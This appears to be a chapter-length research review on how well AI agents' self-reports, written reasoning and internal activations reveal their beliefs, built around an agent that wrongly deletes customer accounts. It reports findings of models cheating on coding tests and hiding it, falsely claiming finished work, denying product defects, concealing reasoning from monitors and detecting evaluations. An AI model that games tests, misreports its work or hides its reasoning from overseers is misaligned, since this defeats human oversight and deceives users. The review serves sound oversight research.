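Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out when verbal reports can serve as data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises their view as a distinction between reporting information a person was already attending to during a task and giving an explanation that takes further inference, such as a justification of a decision. By analogy, an agent's answer to "Which connection are you using?" is safer to rely on than its answer to "Why did you think these were test accounts?", and either answer is safer to rely on if given before the deletion than the next morning. The analogy is loose because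 an agent can answer the first question by rereading its context, while a person cannot reread a past thought.

### Do models have access to their own internal states?

A model might be able to report something about its own processing that an outsider could not work out from the transcript. Researchers call this privileged access.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether several Claude models could notice a pattern added to their activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a comparison text, and used the difference as a pattern for "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. He could check the answer because he knew what he had added. The answer also had to come before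 the pattern had affected the model's text, so that the model couldn't guess from its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the most favourable strength and place in the network. Even in those cases, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the concept and named it correctly. When a model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it may have made that up.

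In another experiment, which bears more directly on agents, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the reply as intentional. So the model based its answer partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. Tampering with those activations can therefore make a model claim it intended an act it did not choose.

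Some apparent introspection is only a bias towards answering "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injecting a pattern into the small model Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which fully accounted for its success at saying whether an injection had occurred. But this bias can't explain how the model could also pick out which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, with up to 88% accuracy compared with 10% for guessing.

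The results also depend on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), telling a model how it might access its earlier states raised its detection of injected concepts to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. Models may therefore be more able to detect injected concepts than they show by default.

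Noticing a planted pattern falls far short of explaining a decision, and results on more ordinary questions are weaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's judgements about whether sentences are grammatical match its own word probabilities no better than they match those of other models. In both cases, the model seems to be applying general knowledge about language models to itself.

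### Causal self-talk

A developer can train an agent to depend on its own reports, instead of asking whether they happen to be true. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried this at DeepMind in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*. Their agent was a network trained by reward to move around rooms in a simulated building, not a language model.

First, a decoder, an extra part of the network, turned the agent's memory into a message such as "the gavagai is in the red room". A decoder shows that the memory contains some information, but not that the agent uses it. Feeding the message back to the agent as an input barely helped. The agent already had the same information in its memory, so it could ignore the message.

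The solution was to make the agent forget. In an ordinary step, the agent forms its new memory *m* from its latest observation *x*, its own last message *z* and its old memory:

- *m*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*+1), *z*(*t*), *m*(*t*))

At random moments in training, the researchers replaced the old memory with the one from the start of the episode, and left the message alone:

- *m*′(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*+1), *z*(*t*), *m*(0))

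The agent now had to rely on its message for anything it had learned since the start. In the most successful version, it had to keep earning rewards after the reset, which taught it to write useful messages and to act on them.

The test was a game with a duck in each of four rooms. Each duck had a nonsense name, which the agent could learn by approaching the duck. The agent had to find the duck it was told to collect, and the names occasionally changed places. To check whether the agent acted on its messages, the researchers inserted a false one saying that the wanted duck was in a randomly chosen room, and watched where the agent went. Agents with ordinary decoders ignored the false messages, and those that merely received their messages back followed the false ones only slightly more often than chance. Agents trained with causal self-talk followed them far more often. The effect was weaker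 when the messages were sentences instead of simple codes.

This is stronger evidence than a match between words and actions, because changing the report changed the behaviour. But the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a message. The test therefore shows that the message guides an agent that has forgotten everything else, but leaves open how much it matters to an agent with its memory intact. The researchers also trained the messages against the ducks' true locations, and a developer rarely has equivalent correct answers for an agent's goals or reasons.

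A language-model agent already rereads its own reports, since they stay in its context, but the request, the tool results and everything else in the context also influence what it does. If an engineer changed "this is staging" to "this is production" in the agent's notes, the edit might have no effect as long as the connection's name still contained "staging". Withholding the history, as the Belief-State Engine does, is the closest equivalent to the memory reset.

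### Training reports to follow behaviour

More recent work on language models has looked for ways to tie reports to behaviour without feeding the reports back in. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for fictional characters with secret preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers drew the preferences at random, so that the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and trained it only on choices. In separate conversations, they asked it how much each feature mattered to a character.

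| Stage of training | Match between choices and the secret preferences | Match between reports and the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. At the early stage, the model chose well but gave a poor account of its reasons. Later its reports became accurate, although nobody had trained it to report. Atkinson and colleagues found that the later model stored the preferences in earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce explanations could perhaps reach them. They also found that the components that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in models that reported accurately (0.34 against 0.08). Measuring this overlap might one day let an investigator assess a report without knowing the right answer, but so far the method has worked only in this narrow setting.

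Other researchers train models directly to report on themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model generally learned to explain its own processing better than a different model could learn to explain it, even when the different model was more capable. Closely related models did almost as well on some measures, though, so part of the advantage may come from similar internal formats. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report habits they acquired in training, but leaves open whether this is introspection in the strict sense.

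Models trained to explain their behaviour can give explanations that match their current behaviour, even when the training answers described their earlier behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, taught models to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They took the correct answers from each model's behaviour before this training, and the training then slightly altered that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models' explanations fitted the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. This happened only when the training also kept the models' behaviour close to the original. Changes to the activations that shifted a model's answer also tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

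The engineer could ask the staging agent, "If this connection had a different name, would you still delete these accounts?" Unlike the answer to "Why did you do it?", the answer to this question can be checked by changing the name and running the agent again on a practice database. But she would have to suspect that the name affected the agent's decision before she thought to ask.

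## How much does a model's written reasoning reveal?

An agent composes its answer to "Why did you delete these accounts?" after the deletion, so the answer can't have helped cause it. In the staging case, the reasoning "No payments, so these are test accounts" was already in the context when the model produced the delete call, and could have helped cause the call. How far an operator can rely on such reasoning depends partly on whether the model needed to write it out, and recent models can do more without doing so.

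### Reasoning as part of the computation

A typical language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one before. This limits how many dependent steps the model can take between one token and the next. It can take more steps by writing an intermediate result into the text and then using that text as input, much as a person doing long multiplication works from the figures already on the paper. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, call this serial computation and note that it exposes some of the reasoning before the model acts.

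If a problem takes more steps than a model's layers allow, the model has to write some of them down. It can make an easy decision without writing anything, though it may write something anyway. The staging agent's decision was probably easy, since getting from "no payments" to "delete" takes about one step. Its written line of reasoning may therefore have been only a comment on a choice already made in the activations.

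Anwar and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning detectably affects its answer. They cut off the reasoning at successive points, let the model finish from each one, and checked whether adding the next stretch of text changed the probability of its original answer. On hard science questions, 41.9% of the reasoning texts from the open model GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one stretch that clearly shifted this probability by more than 0.10. On moral judgements about everyday disputes, the figure for a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, was 15.0%. The method misses small effects spread over many sentences, and the two figures come from different models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that each step in the text moved the model towards its answer.

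The same researchers explain that written reasoning is very useful in some cases and poor in others because training shapes it to help the model produce a high-scoring answer. An engineer who reads it to find out whether the agent knew it was in production is using it for another purpose. The reasoning will probably mention which database the agent was using if working that out helped the agent do its job, but otherwise ordinary training gives the model no reason to write it down.

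### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the behaviour. Faithfulness is hard to test because the tester would already need to know that process. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore measures monitorability instead. It defines this as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. The monitor is another language model that reads the agent's record.

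Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor cannot read French. Monitorability also depends on what the monitor is trying to find out. A monitor that read "No payments, so these are test accounts" could predict that the agent was about to delete something, but could not tell whether the agent knew which database it was in.

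Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Suppose an agent immediately decides to cheat, then writes an invented justification that mentions the cheat. The justification misdescribes how the agent decided, but the monitor still catches the cheating. Guan and colleagues argue that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness, and this seems right for a company that wants to block harmful actions. But our engineer wants to know whether the agent mistook production for staging. That question is about the agent's process, and she could only partly answer it from a high monitorability score.

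### Intervention, process and outcome-property tests

To score a monitor, the testers need to know the right answer in each case. Guan and colleagues use three ways of arranging this.

An intervention test changes one thing in the model's input and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. One set of medical questions first omits and then restores a section of the patient's file, such as the laboratory results. If restoring the results changes the diagnosis, the reasoning should show the model using them. The monitor's instructions always state that the model received the extra information, even when it didn't, so the monitor can't score well by repeating them. The test resembles our engineer's experiment of rerunning the agent with an added line about live customers, but it also checks whether the agent's text would have revealed the influence.

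Process tests use problems that have only a few routes to the answer. In one, the model has to work out the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) that travels 1,000 metres in the laboratory and lives for 2 microseconds. Dividing distance by lifetime gives a speed faster than light, so the model has to use relativity. Experts listed three acceptable routes, each based on particular theorems. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor looks for signs of that route in the reasoning. The experts may have missed a route, though other experts reviewed each question.

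In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to detect something that the testers can establish from the result, such as cheating. They might give the model a programming task with a required running time that no honest solution can achieve. If the program then passes all its tests, the model must have cheated. In one example, a model considered tampering with the program's clock and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". In another, the model cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

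### How the score works

The measure that Guan and colleagues use, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

- g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

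The measure has to allow comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. In this invented example, a monitor is equally good at reading two agents, but agent B cheats a tenth as often:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs, out of 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Cheating runs that the monitor flags | 160 | 16 |
| Honest runs that the monitor flags | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of all flags that are correct | 80% | 25% |
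| g-mean² | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |

Both agents get the same score, which is right for comparing how revealing their reasoning is. But anyone reviewing agent B's flags will find three false alarms for every real case. An operator needs both figures, because a good score doesn't guarantee a manageable number of alerts.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because testers can't tell whether the change caused the behaviour in any given run. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a four-option question and a hint. Without the hint, the model guesses, so it picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. The testers see only the 25% and 85% rates, from which they can infer that the hint accounts for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about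 71%, of the hinted answers.

They then set that share as the monitor's target. If the monitor flags 71% or more of the hinted answers, the true positive factor in its score is 1. If it flags half of them, the factor is 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.70. For these tests, the second factor is the square root of the product of the true negative rates with and without the hint. If both rates are 0.95, the monitor that flags half the hinted answers gets a final score of about 0.67.

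This standard is lenient. In the example, the hint caused 80 of every 85 hinted answers (94%), so a monitor could miss nearly a quarter of those 80 and still get a full score. The measure also becomes unreliable when an intervention has almost no effect, as happened with a test of deliberate underperformance during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released a method for filtering out such cases.

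### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Guan and colleagues gave monitors three views of the same runs: only the written reasoning, only the actions (tool calls, their results and final answers), and both together. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions, and those that saw everything generally did best. This result held across the amounts of reasoning the researchers tried.

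So an operator who keeps only a runtime log loses the more informative half of the record. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. When a model reasoned briefly, the researchers could often replace it with a smaller model that reasoned for longer, though the replacement was slightly less capable and needed more computing. In many of the tests, the monitor's scores improved substantially when the researchers asked models follow-up questions and gave it the reasoning they wrote in reply. This suggests that when our engineer questions the agent the next morning, it would help to read the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, though the researchers call the finding preliminary.

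One exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the least monitorable reasoning of the models tested but scored relatively well when the monitor saw only its actions and answers. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at reading reasoning from other OpenAI models. Monitors also did badly on tasks with broken tools or missing information, where the model misbehaved by falsely telling the user that the work was complete. A model can write one false sentence without reasoning about it first, so the monitors often had nothing to find. False claims of finished work are among the most common faults in agents' reports, and written reasoning may help least in detecting them.

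The study found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, had not materially reduced monitorability in two large OpenAI training runs, and that the trends gave grounds for cautious optimism. Earlier that year, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with contributors from several competing laboratories, that the opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning might be fragile.

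### Harder problems without written steps

By December 2026, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that this was happening in some cases "faster than we anticipated".

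One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without showing any working, and graded each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

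A decision like the staging agent's would take a person a few seconds, so even the earlier models could presumably have made it without writing out any reasoning. The newer models may also be able to work through a longer plan, such as how to get round a missing permission, without writing it down. Mathematics problems are only a rough guide to this, since an agent's plan also depends on what its tools return along the way.

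Developers have reported the same trend in their own models. According to OpenAI's safety document (system card) for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Google acknowledged a decline for its Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网科技. The 2025 position paper, whose signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked developers to measure and report such changes. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, developers now file this information with the EU's AI Office.

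OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the change to several stages of a model's development. The researchers studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. They found these influences:

| Stage or choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better reasoning without writing |
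| Some changes to the network's architecture | Better reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning |
| Training on text generated by models | Can increase control over written reasoning |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Lowering it is much of the purpose of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lowering perplexity makes a model's written reasoning harder to monitor, and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish figures on this link. To avoid the problem, developers would have to give up some of the model's general ability.

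A model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning it needs to write down, because a fixed number of layers limits the serial steps it can take before writing each token. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends its data through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before it writes. If the report is right, some of the serial computation that earlier models did in their written reasoning now happens inside the network.

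OpenAI's researchers describe both of their measures as imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its working may write it out anyway. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### Control over written reasoning

A model might also write at length but leave out what a reader most wants to know. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could hardly do this. OpenAI built more than 13,000 tasks that combined ordinary test problems with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lower case, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to each sentence. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Their reasoning often stated that they were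 breaking the instruction, but they continued to do so.

Models had slightly more control over their written reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that models that cannot keep their reasoning in lower case are unlikely to be able to hide a plan.

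Nine months later, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggled to keep doing this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's November study is also less reassuring about reinforcement learning, which it lists among the things that can increase a model's control over its reasoning. That control decreased in the small open model trained on mathematics, so the effect may depend on what developers reward and how, and the March result may not hold for other models.

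These findings all concern what models can do when told to. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. According to Anwar and colleagues' description of Google's findings, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to. The written reasoning of such a model is informative by default, but an operator has to trust that nothing in the model's training or context has led it to withhold information.

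Models sometimes take into account that someone may read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. They could have had harmless reasons for this, but it means that the reasoning a developer studies in a test may be fuller, or more guarded, than the reasoning the same model writes for a customer.

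### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

If a developer penalises a model for writing "I'll take a shortcut here", the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Someone who read only its reasoning couldn't tell which had happened. Earlier research that Anwar and colleagues cite found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to detect in that reasoning.

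Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained some models to obscure their reasoning, to see whether their tests would detect the change. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, some of it eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel", and monitorability fell sharply. They penalised another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating on its tasks. This reduced monitorability in only one of the 13 tests, and only slightly, so a company that ran just a few tests could easily have missed the effect. The effect may have been this small because the topics seldom came up in training.

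OpenAI has committed to not putting such pressure directly on the reasoning of its most advanced models. The principle is similar to that of confession training, in which a model's admissions do not reduce the reward for its answer. Following it removes one reason a model might leave information out of its reasoning, but others remain. Training that rewards a better final answer can change the reasoning that leads to it. Developers also reward short reasoning to save computing costs, and a model that learns to be brief may omit steps that a monitor needs.

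A model can learn to conceal its reasoning just by reading about monitors. Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. They then added documents describing a monitor that read the model's reasoning and the threat of a shutdown if the monitor found any sign of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and nobody penalised the model for what it wrote. The model kept denying defects, but its reasoning revealed less about why.

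### Training reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should go further and train for monitorability directly. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly has produced limited and inconsistent gains in earlier work. It also requires the developer to decide in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. They instead reward reasoning that is informative about whatever the model does next. The quantity they want to increase is conditional mutual information:

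- *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

*X* is the prompt, *Z* the written reasoning and *O* the output. The expression measures how much a reader who already has the prompt learns about the output by reading the reasoning. To estimate it, the researchers sample *n* pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt and give each pair a reward:

- *r*(*i*) = (1 / length of *o*(*i*)) × [log *π*(*o*(*i*) | *x*, *z*(*i*)) − log((1/*n*) Σ *π*(*o*(*i*) | *x*, *z*(*k*)))]

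Here *π* is the probability that the model assigns to an output, and the sum runs over all *n* pieces of reasoning. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average piece of reasoning.

Suppose the staging agent runs four times from the same context and deletes the accounts in one run, and that "delete" is a single token. If the probability of "delete" is 0.9 after the reasoning from that run and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three, the average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If "delete" is equally likely after all four, the reward is log(1), which is 0, because the reasoning made no difference.

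A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, for example by starting its reasoning with "Well" whenever it was about to delete something. To discourage this, the method limits how far the model's output after a given piece of reasoning may drift from what the original model would have produced. Starting with "Well" would not have made the original model more likely to delete something, so using the word as a code incurs a penalty. The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning, which concentrates training on the rest.

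The researchers tried this on models whose reasoning had become uninformative. One was a small programming model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on its tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. Another was their copy of the customer-support model that concealed defects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
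| Programming: other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: replies that deny a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the programming model, the monitor's g-mean² rose substantially, from about 0.01 to 0.36, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, because a model rewarded only for writing more reached the same length and the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheats. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught more cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions.

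In a third experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which lowered its monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. It also helped models whose reasoning had not first been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor used the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter.

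Much of the improvement came from changed behaviour. The programming model mostly stopped cheating and wrote correct programs, and the reasoning it wrote with them was reasoning that the original model would already have followed with correct programs. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, and distinguish it from revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. Developers welcome replacement, but it is less useful to someone investigating a past incident, because the retrained model is not the one that caused it.

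Some evidence suggests that the reasoning also became more faithful. Before the training, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the expected test results built in. Afterwards, it more often described what the program did. The reasoning also had more influence on the output in the programming and customer-support experiments, but not on the safety tests.

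The objective concerns outputs, however, and reasoning can make an output perfectly predictable while omitting the belief behind it. "I will now delete the 1,240 accounts with no payments" would earn the staging agent a high reward even though it doesn't mention the database. Such training might make agents state their actions more reliably without making their assumptions any clearer. The researchers haven't yet extended the method to agents that take many steps, for which sampling alternatives takes a lot of compute, and they don't establish whether the gains would last through further training.

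### Operators often see only a summary

The results from *Monitoring Monitorability* come from monitors that read the full reasoning. Guan and colleagues left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because those models give outside developers only summarised reasoning. Codex likewise gives its users a short summary and an encrypted block. The model's provider can run a monitor on the full reasoning, but an operator who builds an agent on that model usually can't.

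A summary may be accurate overall but omit the detail that matters. Suppose the staging agent had written two pages about batch sizes and noted halfway through that "some of these have logged in today, which is odd for test data, but the request is clear". A fair two-line summary would mention only the plan to delete the accounts in three batches. The engineer would conclude that the agent had never noticed the customers, even though the full text showed that it had seen the warning sign and carried on.

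## Can beliefs and goals be read from a model's activations?

Even the full text might have omitted the logins, because an agent can register something in its activations without writing it down. Anyone who runs an open model can save its activations at every layer and token, but only the provider can do this for a closed model. The hard part is turning thousands of numbers into a statement such as "the agent takes this database to be the staging copy".

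### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, the kind of classifier that Aghzal and colleagues used to predict a web agent's invented actions. To build one, a researcher collects texts whose correct labels she knows, runs the model on them and saves the activations *h* from one layer. She then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this score is high for one label and low for the other:

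- *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. A cruder method, which works with few examples, averages the activations for each label and uses the difference between the two averages as *w*.

A probe for whether an agent believes it is being tested needs examples in which the model does believe this. Researchers can't label such examples directly, so they use prompts that should produce that belief. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe made from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one reads like an ordinary user's request and the other explicitly mentions a benchmark or test. The two prompts match in style, length and topic, so the framing should be the main difference the probe can detect.

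Without such matching, a probe can learn to detect a prompt's layout, because benchmark questions often share a format, such as a list of lettered options, that casual requests seldom use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggesting that probes for test awareness may respond to layout and so overestimate how much the model understands about its situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which a signal of context remained after a paired training design broke the link between format and context.

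The exact wording of the prompt also affects the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) put identical tasks inside several test framings and several real-use framings, in every combination. Earlier publications had disagreed about whether test awareness rises or falls with model size, and different choices of framing could reproduce either result. Averaging over many framings reduces this effect, but adding more test questions does not.

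A probe can detect only the distinction that its builder trained it on. Our engineer could train one to separate "staging" from "production" by planting addresses in practice databases. That probe would not detect the problem if the agent knew which environment it was in but had misread "test accounts". To detect that mistake, she would have to anticipate it and train another probe.

A probe can also find information that the model barely uses. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some internal features each responded very strongly to one particular name. Disabling one of these features weakened the model's preference for that name, but with fifteen disabled at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. A probe on those features could therefore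 be highly accurate and still explain little about how the model reached its answer.

### From propositional probes to free text

In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt made an early attempt to list what a model believes about its input. After a model read "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their propositional probes decoded two statements from its activations, that Greg works as a nurse and that Laura works as a physicist. To do this, the probes have to detect the names and jobs and also match each name to the right job.

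The output resembles entries in Chalmers's thought log, but the researchers had to specify the possible relations and values in advance. The probes recovered facts described in the text, whereas a thought log must also include goals and plans. Later researchers mostly trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences instead of adding relations to the list.

### Activation oracles

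An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how this works:

1. The target model, the one under inspection, processes a prompt. The software saves its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens.
2. The oracle is a copy of the same model with a small set of extra trained weights. It receives a prompt containing ten placeholder tokens and a question.
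3. At an early layer, the software adds each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The addition in step 3 follows this rule, where *h* is the saved activation, *r* is the oracle's own, and the bars mean the length of a vector:

- new *r* = *r* + *s* · ‖*r*‖ · *h* / ‖*h*‖

The oracle receives only the direction of *h*, rescaled to a length it can handle. The operator sets the strength *s*, normally 1. Karvonen and colleagues, the original developers, trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and predictions of nearby text.

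Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on target models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The secret word was one of 20, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The oracles either wrote an answer freely or scored each of the 20 words.

| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
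| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Almost all the wrong answers in free text named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Giving it a list to choose from revealed information that it had but left out of its free-text answers. An engineer could likewise offer the choices "staging copy", "production" and "unsure", but only if she already suspected that the database was the problem.

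The oracles' stated confidence was no guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100% confidence on almost every question, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues got a much better signal by asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came back. In one example, the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, but the share of matching answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

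An oracle can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of a model hiding the word "leaf" made it worse at finding "leaf". They had expected it to become especially good at this. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model recovered the hidden words 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had the information but did not report it. An auditor should therefore be cautious when an oracle reports nothing unusual, especially if it was trained on the model under suspicion.

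### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. If an engineer asks whether the agent thinks it is in staging, the oracle may output "yes" because that answer is plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a reader that works without questions.

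A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbaliser describes one activation in text, usually in four or five short passages. The reconstructor uses only that description to approximate the original activation. It has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final adjustment that converts its output into a reconstruction.

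Training tries to make the average squared error between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

- Loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error.

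This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions did turn into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers took two precautions. First, they gave the models a warm start. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Second, they added a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbaliser's choice of words drifts from what it would have written just after the warm start. This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

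The precautions seem to have worked. The reconstructions became only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so they apparently did not depend on a code hidden in the wording. But because of the warm start, the verbaliser learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them.

### Fraction of variance explained

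The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

- FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

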